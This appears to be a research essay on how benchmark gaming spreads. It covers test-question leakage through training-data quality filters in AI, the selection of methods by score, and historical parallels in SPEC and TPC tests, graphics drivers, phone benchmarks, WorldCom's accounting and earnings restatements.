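A practice that inflates scores can also spread because it seems to work and nobody checks why, even if no developer weighs the pros and cons of gaming as game theory assumes. Test questions get into training data by accident, developers keep whatever methods score well, and rivals copy those methods. Everyone involved may believe that the models are getting better.

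### Test questions that pass the quality filter

Developers train language models mostly on web text, much of which is low quality. They therefore use a quality filter, a small program that rates each document, and train on the highest-rated ones. Godey and colleagues tested whether some filters give higher ratings to documents that contain benchmark questions.

The researchers took 99,965 documents from a public collection of web text and added 35 more, each containing one benchmark question with its solution. Fifteen questions came from MMLU, the general knowledge test, and ten each from GSM8K and GPQA. They then ranked all 100,000 documents with four filters. The filter used to build DCLM, a public training dataset, placed every MMLU and GSM8K question in the top 5%.

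A developer who kept only that top 5% would have 5,000 documents, including those 25 questions. The questions' share of the documents would rise from 0.025% to 0.5%. If the developer trains on the same amount of text as before, each question comes up about 20 times as often, even though filtering adds no new ones.

The DCLM filter was trained to recognise AI-written instructions with answers, and popular posts from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Many of these texts, like many benchmark items, consist of a short question, a direct answer and brief reasoning. Godey and colleagues' own filter, which rates documents on general qualities such as accuracy and clarity, did not favour the test questions much.

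The experiment may exaggerate what happens on real web pages, where other material often surrounds a leaked question. A filter also can only raise the share of questions that have already leaked. But Godey and colleagues found an educational website that had published much of MMLU's electrical engineering section, with answers and explanations, and the DCLM dataset included text from that site.

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo models, so the researchers could search it. They found exact matches for about 1% of MMLU's questions in OLMo-1's data and about 24% in OLMo-2's. The institute had used the DCLM filter for OLMo-2 and a different one for OLMo-1.

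The filter is a plausible explanation for the increase, but the two datasets may have differed in other ways. The percentages are also rough, because some matches are stock phrases such as "Which of the following statements is true?" and the search missed questions that websites had reformatted.

It is harder to tell how much the leaks raised OLMo-2's scores. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 6.2 percentage points higher on the MMLU questions found in its training data than on the rest. But Godey and colleagues' own 8-billion-parameter model, trained on different data, had the same 6.2-point gap. The leaked questions may be easier, or they may have spread so widely that every developer picked them up.

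HellaSwag, the test of choosing the right ending for a passage, allows a better comparison. Many of its questions come from the how-to website WikiHow. The smallest OLMo-2 model scored 4.3 points higher on the WikiHow questions whose text appeared in its training data than on WikiHow questions overall. Other models, which had different training data, showed a difference of 0.5 to 2.6 points between the same two sets of questions. By a rough calculation, OLMo-2's extra advantage added less than one point to its total HellaSwag score, which could still change the order of closely matched models.

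### Methods that survive because they score well

Whether developers adopt a filter depends on how they choose between filters. Godey and colleagues chose their English training data by training four small models on different datasets, comparing the models' average scores on five benchmarks, and keeping the two datasets that produced the best results. The procedure is sensible, but it can't distinguish a filter that improves models from one that lets in test questions.

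Suppose a developer compares two filters for its training data by benchmark score. The first improves the model enough to raise its score by 1 point. The second improves it by only half a point's worth but also lets in test questions, which add another point. The developer adopts the second filter in good faith because it raised the score by 1.5 points instead of 1.

*The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) models a similar process among scientists. It simulates 100 laboratories that never cheat. They test hypotheses, 10% of which are true, and can publish a new finding only if the result is positive. A laboratory that takes more care gets fewer false positives but has time for fewer studies.

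Let e be a laboratory's effort, on a scale from 1 to 100. In each round, the laboratory starts a study with probability

1 − 0.2 log₁₀(e)

If it detects 80% of true effects, it also reports a positive result for a false hypothesis with probability

0.8 / (1 + 0.2e)

The table applies these formulas to three levels of effort, leaving out repeat studies.

| Effort | Chance of starting a study | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 rounds | Share of papers that are wrong |
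|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62.5% | 5% | 7.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76.5% | 20% | 19.9 | 69% |
| 1 | 100% | 67% | 68.0 | 88% |

All the laboratories start with an effort of 75. After each round, an old laboratory closes and a new one opens. The new one inherits the methods of a productive laboratory, occasionally with a small random change, just as graduate students take their supervisors' methods with them when they start their own laboratories. Over a million rounds, effort collapses and false findings come to predominate. This happens without any laboratory lowering its own standards, because the careful ones leave fewer successors.

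Smaldino and McElreath then had the laboratories repeat one another's studies. If a repeat failed, the original laboratory lost 100 times what it had gained from the paper. Even when half of all studies were repeats, effort still fell to its minimum, though more slowly. With enough repeats, careful laboratories did better on average, but a few careless ones always escaped detection and did best of all, so their methods spread. A leaderboard that rewards only first place could favour lucky risk-takers in the same way.

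In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the simulation from its written description and got the same main result. They also found that the original program ignored changes in how often each laboratory repeated earlier studies, a coding error that Smaldino and McElreath (2023) acknowledged in a published correction. With the error fixed, repeat studies at first took over almost completely, because journals in the model accept all of them, even careless ones. Once standards had fallen far enough, careless new research brought greater rewards than repeat studies, and the false-positive rate still ended up at 67%.

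The simulation shows that honest intentions aren't enough to protect standards, but only if its assumptions hold. Data from real science support a weaker claim, that a poor method can survive decades of criticism. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists. For small effects, the average was only 24%, and it did not improve between 1960 and 2011, despite repeated complaints from methodologists. The figures don't show the decline that the simulation would predict.

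The decline is not inevitable. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (2019) discusses reforms that could slow it, such as having journals accept studies before anyone knows the results. Papers published this way report negative results much more often than the general literature.

#### Does the same thing happen in AI?

Selection of this kind needs methods that vary, affect success and pass from one group to another. AI development meets all three conditions because developers use different filters and training recipes, these affect benchmark scores, and successful recipes spread through published datasets and staff who change jobs. For example, Godey and colleagues used a dataset called Tulu-3 to train their models to follow instructions, partly because OLMo-2 models trained on it had performed well. There is no sign that Tulu-3 inflates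 scores, but a dataset that did could have spread for the same reason.

The AI industry also differs from the simulation in important ways. The simulation needs many laboratories that open and close, while a few long-lived companies dominate AI. Methods would therefore have to spread mainly by copying, which Smaldino and McElreath expect to speed up the process. AI developers also have to please customers, so a method that raised scores but ruined the product wouldn't last. Selection should instead favour methods that raise scores and do little visible harm, such as letting a few test questions into the training data.

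In small trials by Godey and colleagues, the data chosen by their own filter did about as well as FineWeb-Edu, a popular dataset that favours educational text. A developer can therefore do well in such trials without a filter that favours test questions. But the team's finished 8-billion-parameter model, before they deliberately added any test questions, averaged 56.3% across twelve tests, against 62.2% for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2. Anyone choosing a filter by these final scores would have dropped theirs, even though an AI judge tended to prefer the model's writing to that of comparable models. The team lists other possible causes of the low scores, including its training software and the mix of data, so the filter may not be to blame.

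### Law schools and a ranking they dislike

Selection can spread gaming even if nobody thinks about the measure. In other cases, people think about the measure constantly, consider it bad, and still reorganise their work around it.

The sociologists Michael Sauder and Wendy Espeland interviewed 137 law school administrators and faculty members about *U.S. News & World Report* magazine's ranking of American law schools. According to ABA Journal's *Law Deans Hate Rankings, but Help Perpetuate Them, Article Says*, they concluded that most schools had adopted strategies to manipulate their rank, and that many were spending heavily in a kind of arms race. The ranking, an "arbitrary yardstick", had come to influence even trivial decisions, and schools helped keep it important by competing over it.

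Espeland and Sauder (2007), in *Rankings and Reactivity*, call this behaviour reactivity, meaning that people change what they do because they are being measured. One of the two mechanisms they describe is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which people make a ranking true by acting on it. Suppose two law schools are equally good, but chance puts one slightly ahead in the rankings. Stronger students apply there, the school's entrance scores rise, and next year it deserves its lead. Between 1996 and 2003, law schools' ranks affected where students chose to go and whom the schools admitted, which magnified differences that had begun as statistical noise.

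The other mechanism is commensuration, or turning different qualities into amounts on a single scale. A law school that trains lawyers for poor rural areas and one that supplies Wall Street firms do different jobs. Once both are ranked, one looks better than the other, and whatever the formula leaves out becomes harder to defend in a budget meeting. If the formula counts entrance scores, a school can climb by moving scholarship money from students in need to students with high scores. That may not involve false reporting, and each dean can justify it by pointing to what other schools do.

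Both mechanisms probably have counterparts in AI. An early lead on Chatbot Arena could become a real one, because developers get more training data when their models appear there often. Commensuration happens whenever a leaderboard uses a single scale to compare a model that writes well with a model that programs well.

The comparison is limited because AI developers have more room to avoid a benchmark they think is bad. They choose which scores to put in their announcements, whereas *U.S. News* decides what a law school's rank depends on. But the law school researchers asked the people involved why they acted as they did, and most evidence about AI developers doesn't include such interviews. Interviewing the staff who choose training data would be valuable, even though some might blame their rivals to excuse themselves.

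### Habits in reporting scores

Baack and colleagues found that AI developers' announcements have a small set of benchmarks in common, but also include a great many that hardly any other developer reports. This suggests that developers don't feel obliged to respond to every score their rivals publish, since their announcements should then all feature the same tests.

In the 2025 announcements studied, AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, was the most common benchmark, appearing in 46.8% of releases. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16%. Based on the published percentages, only about 17 of the 231 benchmarks appeared in announcements from six or more of the 11 developers, and 38.5% of the benchmarks appeared in just one release.

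Developers also built some of these tests themselves. Baack and colleagues count 36 that a developer fully or partly created and then used on its own models, more than half of them from 2025. This looks more like companies trying to stand out than imitating one another, though they may share a habit of choosing flattering tests.

Developers seem to choose some of the shared benchmarks more out of custom than for their original purpose. GPQA Diamond was the most popular benchmark among Western developers. Its creators wanted to help researchers find ways to check answers that non-experts can't verify, but developers mostly present it in announcements as a test of knowledge and reasoning. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, yet only 53.7% of the announcements that featured it described it as one. Some developers presented it as a test of reasoning, and xAI relabelled it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient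 Intelligence" between releases.

Criticism doesn't seem to break these habits. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of the year's mentions of the benchmark in announcements came after that report. Baack and colleagues infer that criticism has little effect on a benchmark's popularity. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly half the year remained and new benchmarks usually take time to catch on. The share might have been even higher without the criticism.

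*The Benchmark Trap* argues that such practices can do harm even if nobody behaves badly, because each one is normal in the field and easy to defend on its own. A developer reports its score on a flawed test because customers look for it, and customers look for it because every announcement includes it. The argument is philosophical and doesn't measure how often this happens, but it explains why a field might keep using a test that few of its members would choose today.

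### Do AI developers copy one another?

There is little direct evidence that one AI developer's gaming leads others to follow. The Gaperon team did cite its rivals' uncleaned data as a reason for not cleaning its own, and outside AI, Huawei defended itself in a similar way when reviewers caught its phones gaming a benchmark. But a small academic team's reasons may not be the same as those of OpenAI or Google. Staff at large companies have legal and commercial reasons not to discuss such decisions, so a lack of public admissions doesn't show that companies ignore their rivals.

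It is easier to see that developers behave alike than to establish why. Meta, Google and Amazon all tested private models on Chatbot Arena in early 2025, but each may have accepted the same offer from LMArena rather than copied the others. During 2025, developers also began to highlight more tests of AI agents and fewer of mathematics and programming. They may have been copying one another, or their models may all have become good enough to work as agents at about the same time.

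Even if one developer did take up a practice because of another, it might only have learned that the practice works, rather than felt forced to keep up with rivals who game benchmarks. The three explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | When do developers start? | What happens if a leading rival stops? |
|---|---|---|
| **Common cause** | When their shared circumstances change, even if they can't see what rivals do | The others continue |
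| **Learning** | When they find out about the method, even from an academic paper | The others continue |
| **Pressure from rivals** | When they believe that close competitors have started | Some of the others stop |

The order in which companies adopt a practice isn't enough to show whether they copied one another. If four companies adopt it one after another, the later three may have copied the first, or they may have had different launch dates.

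Arbitrary details are more useful for telling whether one developer copied another. Two developers could independently decide to test their models with a long time limit, but they are unlikely to make the same odd mistake in the scoring program. The row of Anthropic's figures in OpenAI's Terminal-Bench 4.0 table is a clue of this kind, though borrowing a rival's numbers is very different from copying its gaming.

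A better test would compare developers that face different rivals during the same period. Western and Chinese developers already differ in which benchmarks they report. MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, was the second most popular among Western developers and the thirtieth among Chinese ones. This might be because developers copy their closest competitors, or because the two groups build different products.

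Baack and colleagues have published their dataset, so other researchers could use it to look for copying. For each new benchmark, they could split the developers that hadn't yet reported it into those whose closest rival had just done so and the rest. Suppose 30% of the first group reported the benchmark within three months, but only 10% of the second. A general fashion for the benchmark should affect both groups, so the difference would suggest that developers respond to their closest rivals. The researchers would have to compare developers with similar products, since close rivals also tend to sell similar things to similar customers.

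That would still only show that developers copy each other's choice of tests. To study gaming, researchers could measure inflation by the gap between each model's scores on public and new questions, as in the GSM8K study. If one developer's gap grew after its closest rival's did, while other developers' gaps stayed the same, that would be much better evidence that gaming spreads from one company to another.

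## What happened when computer and phone makers gamed their benchmarks?

Computer and phone makers have competed over benchmark scores for decades, and many have gamed the tests. Their record is the closest parallel to AI, and the evidence is often better because reviewers could run the same test with the gaming switched off. In one case, an executive cited his company's rivals when explaining why it gamed a test.

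### Compilers tuned to one test

In 1988 the computer makers Apollo, Hewlett-Packard, MIPS and Sun founded the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) to agree on fair tests of speed. It became a non-profit consortium of 22 vendors (Dixit, *Overview of the SPEC Benchmarks*), so the competitors wrote the rules themselves. SPEC's first suite, in 1989, had ten programs. A computer's score on each program was how many times faster it ran the program than an older machine did, and its overall score was the geometric mean of the ten scores (the tenth root of their product).

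One of the programs, matrix300, only multiplied matrices and spent 99% of its running time on a single line of code. According to *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, several companies bought or developed special compiler technology to speed it up. A compiler translates a program into instructions for the processor, and the new compilers reordered the multiplication so that the processor fetched data from memory far less often. On one IBM workstation, the new compiler made matrix300 more than nine times faster but had almost no effect on eight of the other nine programs. The gain on matrix300 alone would raise the overall score by about 25%, since the tenth root of nine is roughly 1.25.

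Whether this was gaming is debatable. In *Updated SPEC Benchmarks Released*, Case called the technique legitimate and useful for many programs, but objected to matrix300's weight in the overall score. It is also unclear whether the companies were following one another. Case mainly blamed KAP, a program sold by Kuck & Associates. Computer makers could have started using it because a rival had, or because it was for sale.

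SPEC ended the contest by leaving matrix300 out of its 1992 suite. IBM's POWERstation 560 scored 40% lower for floating-point arithmetic on the new suite than on the old one, and Sun's SPARCstation 2 scored 17% lower. The new suite also added programs, so removing matrix300 doesn't account for all of the difference. Many vendors kept quoting their scores from the 1989 suite, which were usually higher.

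The 1992 suite had a similar weakness. Weicker (1995), in *An Example of Benchmark Obsolescence*, describes how one of its programs, eqntott, spent about four-fifths of its time in one small routine. Compiler writers found several ways to trivialise that routine. SPEC's members had known how much the program relied on it but had not expected this. SPEC's rules banned software designed specifically for its benchmarks, but Weicker, who represented the computer maker Siemens Nixdorf at SPEC, explains that an oddly high score doesn't prove a breach. A better check is to write a program almost identical to the benchmark and see whether the compiler speeds that up as well. This was difficult, and SPEC's members disagreed about whether the organisation should judge such cases. They dropped eqntott from the 1995 suite.

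SPEC's members also delayed a useful reform, a planned rule that vendors publish a baseline score, measured with limited tuning, next to their best one. Tech Monitor reported that SPEC then decided vendors need only make the baseline "available", and suggested that few were including it in their press releases. SPEC made baseline scores compulsory with its 1995 suite and limited them to four compiler options.

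In 2024 SPEC ruled that an Intel compiler had sped up one test in its 2017 suite by using "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset", in a notice quoted by Neowin's *Intel again accused of faking true CPU performance*. SPEC attached the notice to more than 2,600 published results, effectively invalidating them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks*. TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests* traces the ruling to an internal SPEC audit and says that most of the processors were older, so the scores had probably already helped to sell them. The ruling concerned only Intel's compiler, and nothing in it suggests that Intel was responding to a rival.

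### A database feature that few customers could use

The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), another industry consortium, tests how fast database systems process transactions such as bank withdrawals. In the early 1990s its members argued over an option in the Oracle7 database called discrete transactions. The Standish Group, a research firm, said in a report covered by Tech Monitor that this option switched off many of the features that protect data and kept just enough of them to run the TPC-A benchmark. A Usenet post, *Oracle TPC Benchmarks and "discrete transactions"* (1992), says that, among other limits, a discrete transaction failed if it used the same row of a table twice and could not see its own changes.

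IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) all published results for Oracle7 with the option. The practice therefore spread among competing hardware makers, though they all got it from Oracle. At least one rival database maker complained instead. DEC had its own database, Rdb, and a former DEC engineer recalls in *Discrete Transactions and benchmark cheating* (2007) being "incensed" because nobody there could think of a real application for Oracle's option. DEC pushed hard for a TPC rule against "benchmark specials", features that exist only to raise a score. The engineer admits that every product, including Rdb, had features inspired by the TPC's tests, and that some had fairly narrow uses.

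Such a ban is hard to apply. One participant in the argument asked, in *Oracle threatens to sue Standish over an article* (1993), how a vendor could prove that a feature was not a benchmark special. But the rule had some effect. By March 1994, according to another Usenet post, *Discreet transactions?*, Oracle would have to withdraw its TPC-A results that June.

The TPC also tightened its checks, and since 1 January 1994 a TPC auditor has had to approve every result. Vendors must also file a full disclosure report, and a participant in a TPC discussion pointed out that they know their competitors will read it closely. Tech Monitor reported that some vendors had published results for systems that nobody could buy, much as Meta later did with Llama 4. Others had built special low-cost terminals to improve their ratio of price to performance.

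Vendors could still game an audited test if its questions were predictable. Two later TPC benchmarks, TPC-D and TPC-R, used a fixed set of database queries, so vendors could prepare much of the work in advance. IT Jungle (2004) writes that this "torpedoed" both tests. The TPC's members planned to use randomised queries in their next benchmark.

### Graphics drivers that recognised the test

In 2003 the most influential test of graphics cards was 3DMark03, from the Finnish company Futuremark. It measured how quickly a card could draw fixed scenes. A card relies on a driver, the software that passes a program's instructions to it. Futuremark's *Audit Report* (2003) identified eight ways in which drivers from the chip maker Nvidia recognised parts of the benchmark and did less work than it required. In one scene, the driver drew only the part of the sky that the camera would normally show. Members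 of Futuremark's development programme noticed something was wrong because their version of the benchmark let them move the camera.

Futuremark blocked the detection with trivial changes to its code that left the amount of work the same. The score of Nvidia's GeForce FX 5900 Ultra then fell by 19.4%, from 5,806 to 4,679. Futuremark reported the drop as 24.1%, which is the amount by which the old score exceeded the corrected one. The score of a card from Nvidia's rival ATI fell by 1.9%, almost entirely because of one scene, and ATI admitted having optimised its drivers for the test. The audit can't show whether either company was responding to the other. Since Nvidia had gained far more, a buyer who assumed that all scores were equally inflated would still have been misled.

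Less than two weeks after the audit, Futuremark backed down and said in a joint statement with Nvidia that the driver design was "an application specific optimisation and not a cheat". The Register's *FutureMark* (2003) suggested that the company could not risk antagonising Nvidia, and that lawyers on both sides had won concessions. Graphics companies helped pay for 3DMark by joining its development programme, which Nvidia had left earlier that year.

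Tom's Hardware found that a new Nvidia driver had switched the blocked optimisations back on, which raised the same card's score from 4,729 to 5,715. In August Futuremark announced that Nvidia had rejoined the programme. In September, after months of talks with the main manufacturers, Futuremark published rules that prohibited drivers from detecting 3DMark and banned all optimisations specific to it. The rules banned what Nvidia had done, although Nvidia avoided being labelled a cheat. TechPowerUp later reported that an Intel driver had used similar optimisations, so the rules did not end the practice across the industry.

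### "Huawei cannot stay silent"

In July 2013 the review site AnandTech showed that Samsung's Galaxy S4 phone detected certain benchmark apps and ran faster for them. *They're (Almost) All Dirty* (Lal Shimpi and Klug, 2013) then reported results for 13 phones and tablets. Eight of them, from Asus, HTC, LG and Samsung, detected at least one benchmark and immediately ran the processor at full speed instead of speeding it up gradually as normal. Of the manufacturers AnandTech had worked with, only Apple and Motorola seemed never to have sold such a device.

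The gains were small, at most 5% on processor tests and around 10% on graphics tests. All the leading phones seemed to inflate their scores on one test, Vellamo, which Lal Shimpi and Klug thought made the practice rather pointless. This is close to pure signal jamming, yet they considered it "almost impossible to get any one vendor to be the first to stop".

They had no direct evidence that the companies were copying each other. Each manufacturer had its own list of apps to recognise, and the lists only partly overlapped. But all eight devices recognised the same popular app, AnTuTu, so the companies may have been watching one another or just the scores that buyers looked at. Bad publicity did not stop Samsung at first. Its Galaxy Note 3, which AnandTech tested after exposing the Galaxy S4, recognised six of the seven benchmarks in the survey, while the S4 recognised three. Lal Shimpi and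 Klug acknowledged that Samsung may not have had time to change the Note 3.

In November 2013, Futuremark announced in *3DMark delists Android devices with suspicious scores* (2013) that it had removed suspect devices, including HTC and Samsung models, from its rankings. The following March, it restored two Samsung phones after an update made them comply, and took credit for the change. Futuremark said that no other benchmark developer had delisted any devices, so bad publicity may have contributed as much as the delisting. Frumusanu and Cutress (2018) report in *Huawei & Honor's Recent Benchmarking Behaviour* that most manufacturers then behaved for several years.

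The two AnandTech reviewers found that new phones from Huawei and its Honor brand did not fit the pattern. When the Honor Play detected a benchmark, it ran nearly twice as fast and used nearly twice as much power. The reviewers raised this with Wang Chenglu, Huawei's head of consumer software, at a trade show. By their account, he said that other companies ran the same video-game benchmarks and scored well, so "Huawei cannot stay silent". He added that other Android manufacturers "also mislead with their numbers" and that this was becoming "common practice in China".

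This is one of the clearest statements by any company that it gamed a benchmark because its rivals did. However, it comes from the reviewers' summary of a conversation, and Wang was excusing manipulation they had already caught. His claim about rivals was only partly right. Android Authority tested ten phones and found inflated scores on two from Huawei and three from Oppo, another Chinese company, but not on those from Samsung, HMD, or the Chinese companies OnePlus and Xiaomi. But even a mistaken belief about rivals could push a company past its tipping point.

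Huawei was then the world's second-largest smartphone maker, so it wasn't fighting for survival either. Frumusanu and Cutress replied that the company should have exposed competitors that gamed benchmarks instead of doing the same.

UL (2018), which by then ran 3DMark, confirmed the finding by testing phones with both the public app and a private version that did the same work. It delisted four models. The next day, UL and Huawei announced an agreement that Huawei would let users turn on the faster mode themselves, after which UL would restore the scores. UL's rules allow such modes if they are off by default.

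In April 2026, UL Solutions' *3DMark delisting of REDMAGIC 11 Pro phones* (2026) reported the same trick on two gaming phones. The test made parts of the phones hotter than 50°C. The manufacturer, Nubia, defended its settings without blaming its rivals. It told Android Authority that the settings showed the hardware's true capabilities and that users could turn on the same performance for any demanding app (*Nubia defends the ethics of REDMAGIC 11 Pro benchmark manipulation*, 2026).

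| Year | Phone | Test | Score inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Samsung Galaxy Note 3 | AndEBench (processor) | 4.4% |
| 2013 | Samsung Galaxy Note 3 | Basemark X (graphics, off screen) | 10% |
| 2018 | Honor Play | GFXBench (graphics) | 91% |
| 2018 | Huawei and Honor phones | 3DMark | up to 47% |
| 2026 | RedMagic 11 Pro phones | 3DMark | up to 24% |

Manufacturers who returned to gaming benchmarks gained much more from it than Samsung did in 2013, though the figures are only roughly comparable because the tests differ.

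### Why did it keep coming back?

Gaming a phone benchmark takes little work, and the companies that were caught suffered little lasting harm. Nvidia got a retraction, while Samsung and Huawei could have their scores restored once they changed their software. Harsher penalties might work better, but these did not stop the next company from trying.

Evaluators were seldom the first to notice manipulation. Journalists and members of Futuremark's programme first raised suspicions about Nvidia, AnandTech about Samsung and Huawei, and a YouTuber about the RedMagic phones. SPEC's audit of Intel's compiler is an exception. Once someone was suspicious, manipulation was easy to detect, because the evaluator only had to run a renamed or slightly altered copy of the test.

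Easy detection also protects people who don't game the test. In March 2026 Intel had a new tool that rewrote programs to run faster, but it worked on only a short list of programs, including the benchmark Geekbench 6. Primate Labs' *Geekbench 6 and Intel's Binary Optimization Tool* (2026) found that the tool raised overall scores by up to 8%, and some individual tests by up to 40%. HotHardware's *Geekbench Warns Intel's New Optimization Tool Can Skew CPU Benchmark Results* notes that Intel had told reviewers about the tool and left it off by default. But Primate Labs could not tell who had used it, so it put a warning on every result from a processor that supported the tool. The following month, Club386 (2026) reported that a new version of Geekbench could limit the warning to runs that used the tool.

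Letting competitors write the rules had mixed results. They understood the tricks and had a reason to report one another, as DEC did. But they also had a reason to keep the rules loose, which may be why SPEC took so long to require baseline scores. Futuremark was a separate company but was not independent of the manufacturers that helped fund it.

### Where AI differs

AI evaluators can't detect gaming as easily. A renamed phone benchmark does exactly the same work, so any difference in the score is inflation. A language model's score can be inflated by exposure to the questions themselves, so an evaluator has to write new ones, and the score may drop only because those are harder. The compiler disputes are a better parallel. Weicker's near-copies of a benchmark served the same purpose as the rewritten GSM8K problems, and compiler writers could often argue that their work helped other users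 too, as can AI developers who train on the test task.

Gaming is also harder to undo in AI. Samsung could fix its phones with an update, but a developer whose model has memorised test answers may have to retrain it. Special versions such as Meta's experimental Maverick are an exception, because the evaluator can test the public version instead.

AI developers also disclose less to one another. A database company that broke the TPC's rules could expect a competitor to find out from its disclosure report. AI developers rarely publish their training data, so a rival who suspects contamination has much less evidence to examine. Test settings would be easier to disclose. Under a rule like SPEC's, the four developers who published DeepSWE scores in September 2026 would each have had to report a score from a standard set-up beside their best one, and readers could have seen how much of each company's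 lead came from tuning.

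## When did rivals follow a cheat in accounting, car testing and sport?

Many professional cyclists have said that they doped because their rivals did, and there is good reason to believe them. In accounting and car testing, companies that cheated often hurt their competitors, but it is hard to show that the competitors copied them.

### WorldCom and its competitors

WorldCom was one of the three largest American long-distance telephone companies, with AT&T and Sprint. It paid other companies to carry calls over their networks, and in 2001 it recorded about $3.1 billion of these fees as investments. A company subtracts an ordinary cost from its profit at once but spreads the cost of an investment over several years. WorldCom therefore reported a pre-tax profit of $2.4 billion for 2001 instead of a loss of $662 million. It admitted the false accounting in June 2002 and filed for bankruptcy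 the next month.

While WorldCom's accounting fraud lasted, it made honest competitors look badly run. *The Failure of Good Intentions* (Sidak, 2003) quotes William Esrey, Sprint's chief executive: "We kept asking ourselves what we were doing wrong." Esrey said the pressure to match WorldCom's false results led to foolish investments and unsustainably low prices across the industry.

WorldCom's executives also claimed that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. Competitors couldn't easily check this, because companies kept their traffic data secret and WorldCom carried over a third of the traffic. Sidak argues that these rivals believed the claim and spent billions of dollars on networks that nobody needed.

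A dishonest company also has to act as if its figures were true. *The Economic Consequences of Accounting Fraud in Product Markets* (Sadka, 2006) argues that a firm claiming unusually low costs must cut its prices or sell more, because otherwise investors would wonder why it wasn't using its advantage. Suppose a firm's true cost of supplying q units is 2q², but it claims q². At a market price of 10, it would earn the most, 12.5, by selling 2.5 units. To match its claim, it has to sell 5 units. It then reports a profit of 25 but earns nothing, because its revenue of 50 equals its true cost. The extra supply also lowers the market price, so competitors lose money even if they never believed the accounts.

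Sadka's figures for the industry fit this account.

| | 1999 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| **WorldCom's market share** | 23.7% | 23.5% |
| **AT&T's market share** | 40.4% | 37.5% |
| **Sprint's market share** | 9.8% | 9.3% |
| **AT&T's operating margin** | 32% | 30% |
| **Sprint's operating margin** | 30% | 25% |
| **Average revenue per minute, interstate calls** | 11 cents | 8 cents |

Prices would probably have fallen even without the fraud, since new technology was letting each optical fibre carry far more traffic. Sadka points out that two Canadian telephone companies kept or improved their margins in the same years, but this is limited support for his case because it covers only two companies in a different market.

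Michael Armstrong, who ran AT&T at the time, later blamed WorldCom's fraud for cost-cutting that included 20,000 job losses, and for the decision to break up the company. He was defending his own record, but the pressure he described was real. AT&T and Sprint both came under pressure and made cuts, but neither Sidak nor Sadka presents evidence that either company falsified its accounts in response. Another carrier, Qwest, did inflate its revenue in those years, but it was already doing so before WorldCom's fraud came to light, and the boom they shared could explain both frauds.

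Competition doesn't fully explain WorldCom's own conduct either. WorldCom's *Report of Investigation* calls the company's chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, the source of its culture and of much of the pressure that led to the fraud. Sidak suggests that the company may have used the fraud to harm its competitors. Sadka thinks it more likely that managers falsified the accounts for their own gain and then had to set prices to match.

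AT&T and Sprint shares fell when WorldCom admitted its fraud, even though competitors might have expected to gain customers from its collapse. Over the three days around the admission, the shares fell 5% more than the movement of the whole market would predict, a loss of $2.5 billion. Sidak adds a loss of $5.3 billion for equipment makers, but their combined fall was not statistically significant. Several telecommunications companies had hired him to analyse the fraud, so he was not disinterested.

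Gleason, Jenkins and Johnson (2008), in *The Contagion Effects of Accounting Restatements*, found that when a company corrects its accounts and its shares fall, shares in other companies in the industry tend to fall too. The fall is larger for companies that rely heavily on accruals, meaning income and costs recorded before any cash changes hands. Investors seem to suspect that these companies' accounts are also unreliable. An honest company can therefore suffer both when it looks worse than a cheating rival and when investors learn about the cheating.

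### Does exposing one company encourage others?

Shleifer gives earnings manipulation as another example of misconduct that competition can spread. A company that inflates its earnings can raise its share price and then use its shares to buy other companies or attract staff. An honest company with cheaper shares may become a takeover target. Young technology companies that sold shares to cover their running costs might not have survived without creative accounting.

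By Shleifer's reasoning, misconduct spreads when it gives a company an advantage over honest competitors. An importer who bribes a customs officer to reduce a tariff can undercut those who pay in full, so they come under pressure to pay bribes too. If the officer instead demands a bribe on top of the full tariff, the importer's costs go up, and he has a reason to complain to the police. The first kind of corruption spreads through competition between importers, but the second does not. (It may still spread if officials have to buy their jobs and need bribes to recover the money.)

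*Evidence on Contagion in Earnings Management* (Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal, 2015) tested whether a company was more likely to start manipulating its earnings if others in its industry had announced restatements, which are public corrections of past accounts, in the previous year. The study used 2,376 restatements from 1997 to 2008, leaving out those that raised profits.

A bad year might tempt a whole industry to manipulate its accounts at once, so Kedia and colleagues looked at the timing. On average, companies restated their accounts 2.6 years after they began manipulating them. A competitor that started in that period might have faced the same pressures, or learned the method privately from a shared auditor or board member. The researchers therefore counted only companies that started after the public announcement of the restatement as evidence of contagion.

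The study compared industries a quarter of the way from the bottom and from the top in their share of recent restatements. In 1997–1999, a company was 15% more likely to start manipulating its earnings in the industry with more restatements. In 2000–2002, the difference was 11%. These effects are small in absolute terms because only 2.4% of companies started manipulating earnings in an average year. A 15% increase amounts to fewer than four extra companies per thousand.

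Companies tended to manipulate the same kind of account, such as revenue, as the exposed company had. The effect was absent where the exposed company faced action from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, or a class-action lawsuit from investors. It also disappeared in 2003–2005, after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened corporate accounting rules, but returned among companies in the same industry in 2006–2008.

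Kedia and colleagues conclude that companies learned both how to manipulate their accounts and how mild the consequences might be, which is different from being forced to keep up with a cheat. A restatement removes the false profits that honest competitors had struggled to match, so competitive pressure should fall just when contagion is supposed to begin. For the years before 2003, the researchers also found contagion among companies in the same metropolitan area, many of them in different industries. These companies could learn from a neighbour's light punishment even if they didn't compete with that neighbour.

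Manipulation may not have spread from company to company. In *Do Cohort Restatements Generate Contagion?*, Lewis-Western, Seidel and Wilkins (2026) reproduced Kedia and colleagues' result but found that it depended on how the main variables were measured. When they measured those variables with less error, companies in the same industry or area appeared to manipulate their earnings at the same time as the exposed company, and to report less aggressively afterwards. This study probably deserves more weight because it reproduced the earlier result and identified what it depended on.

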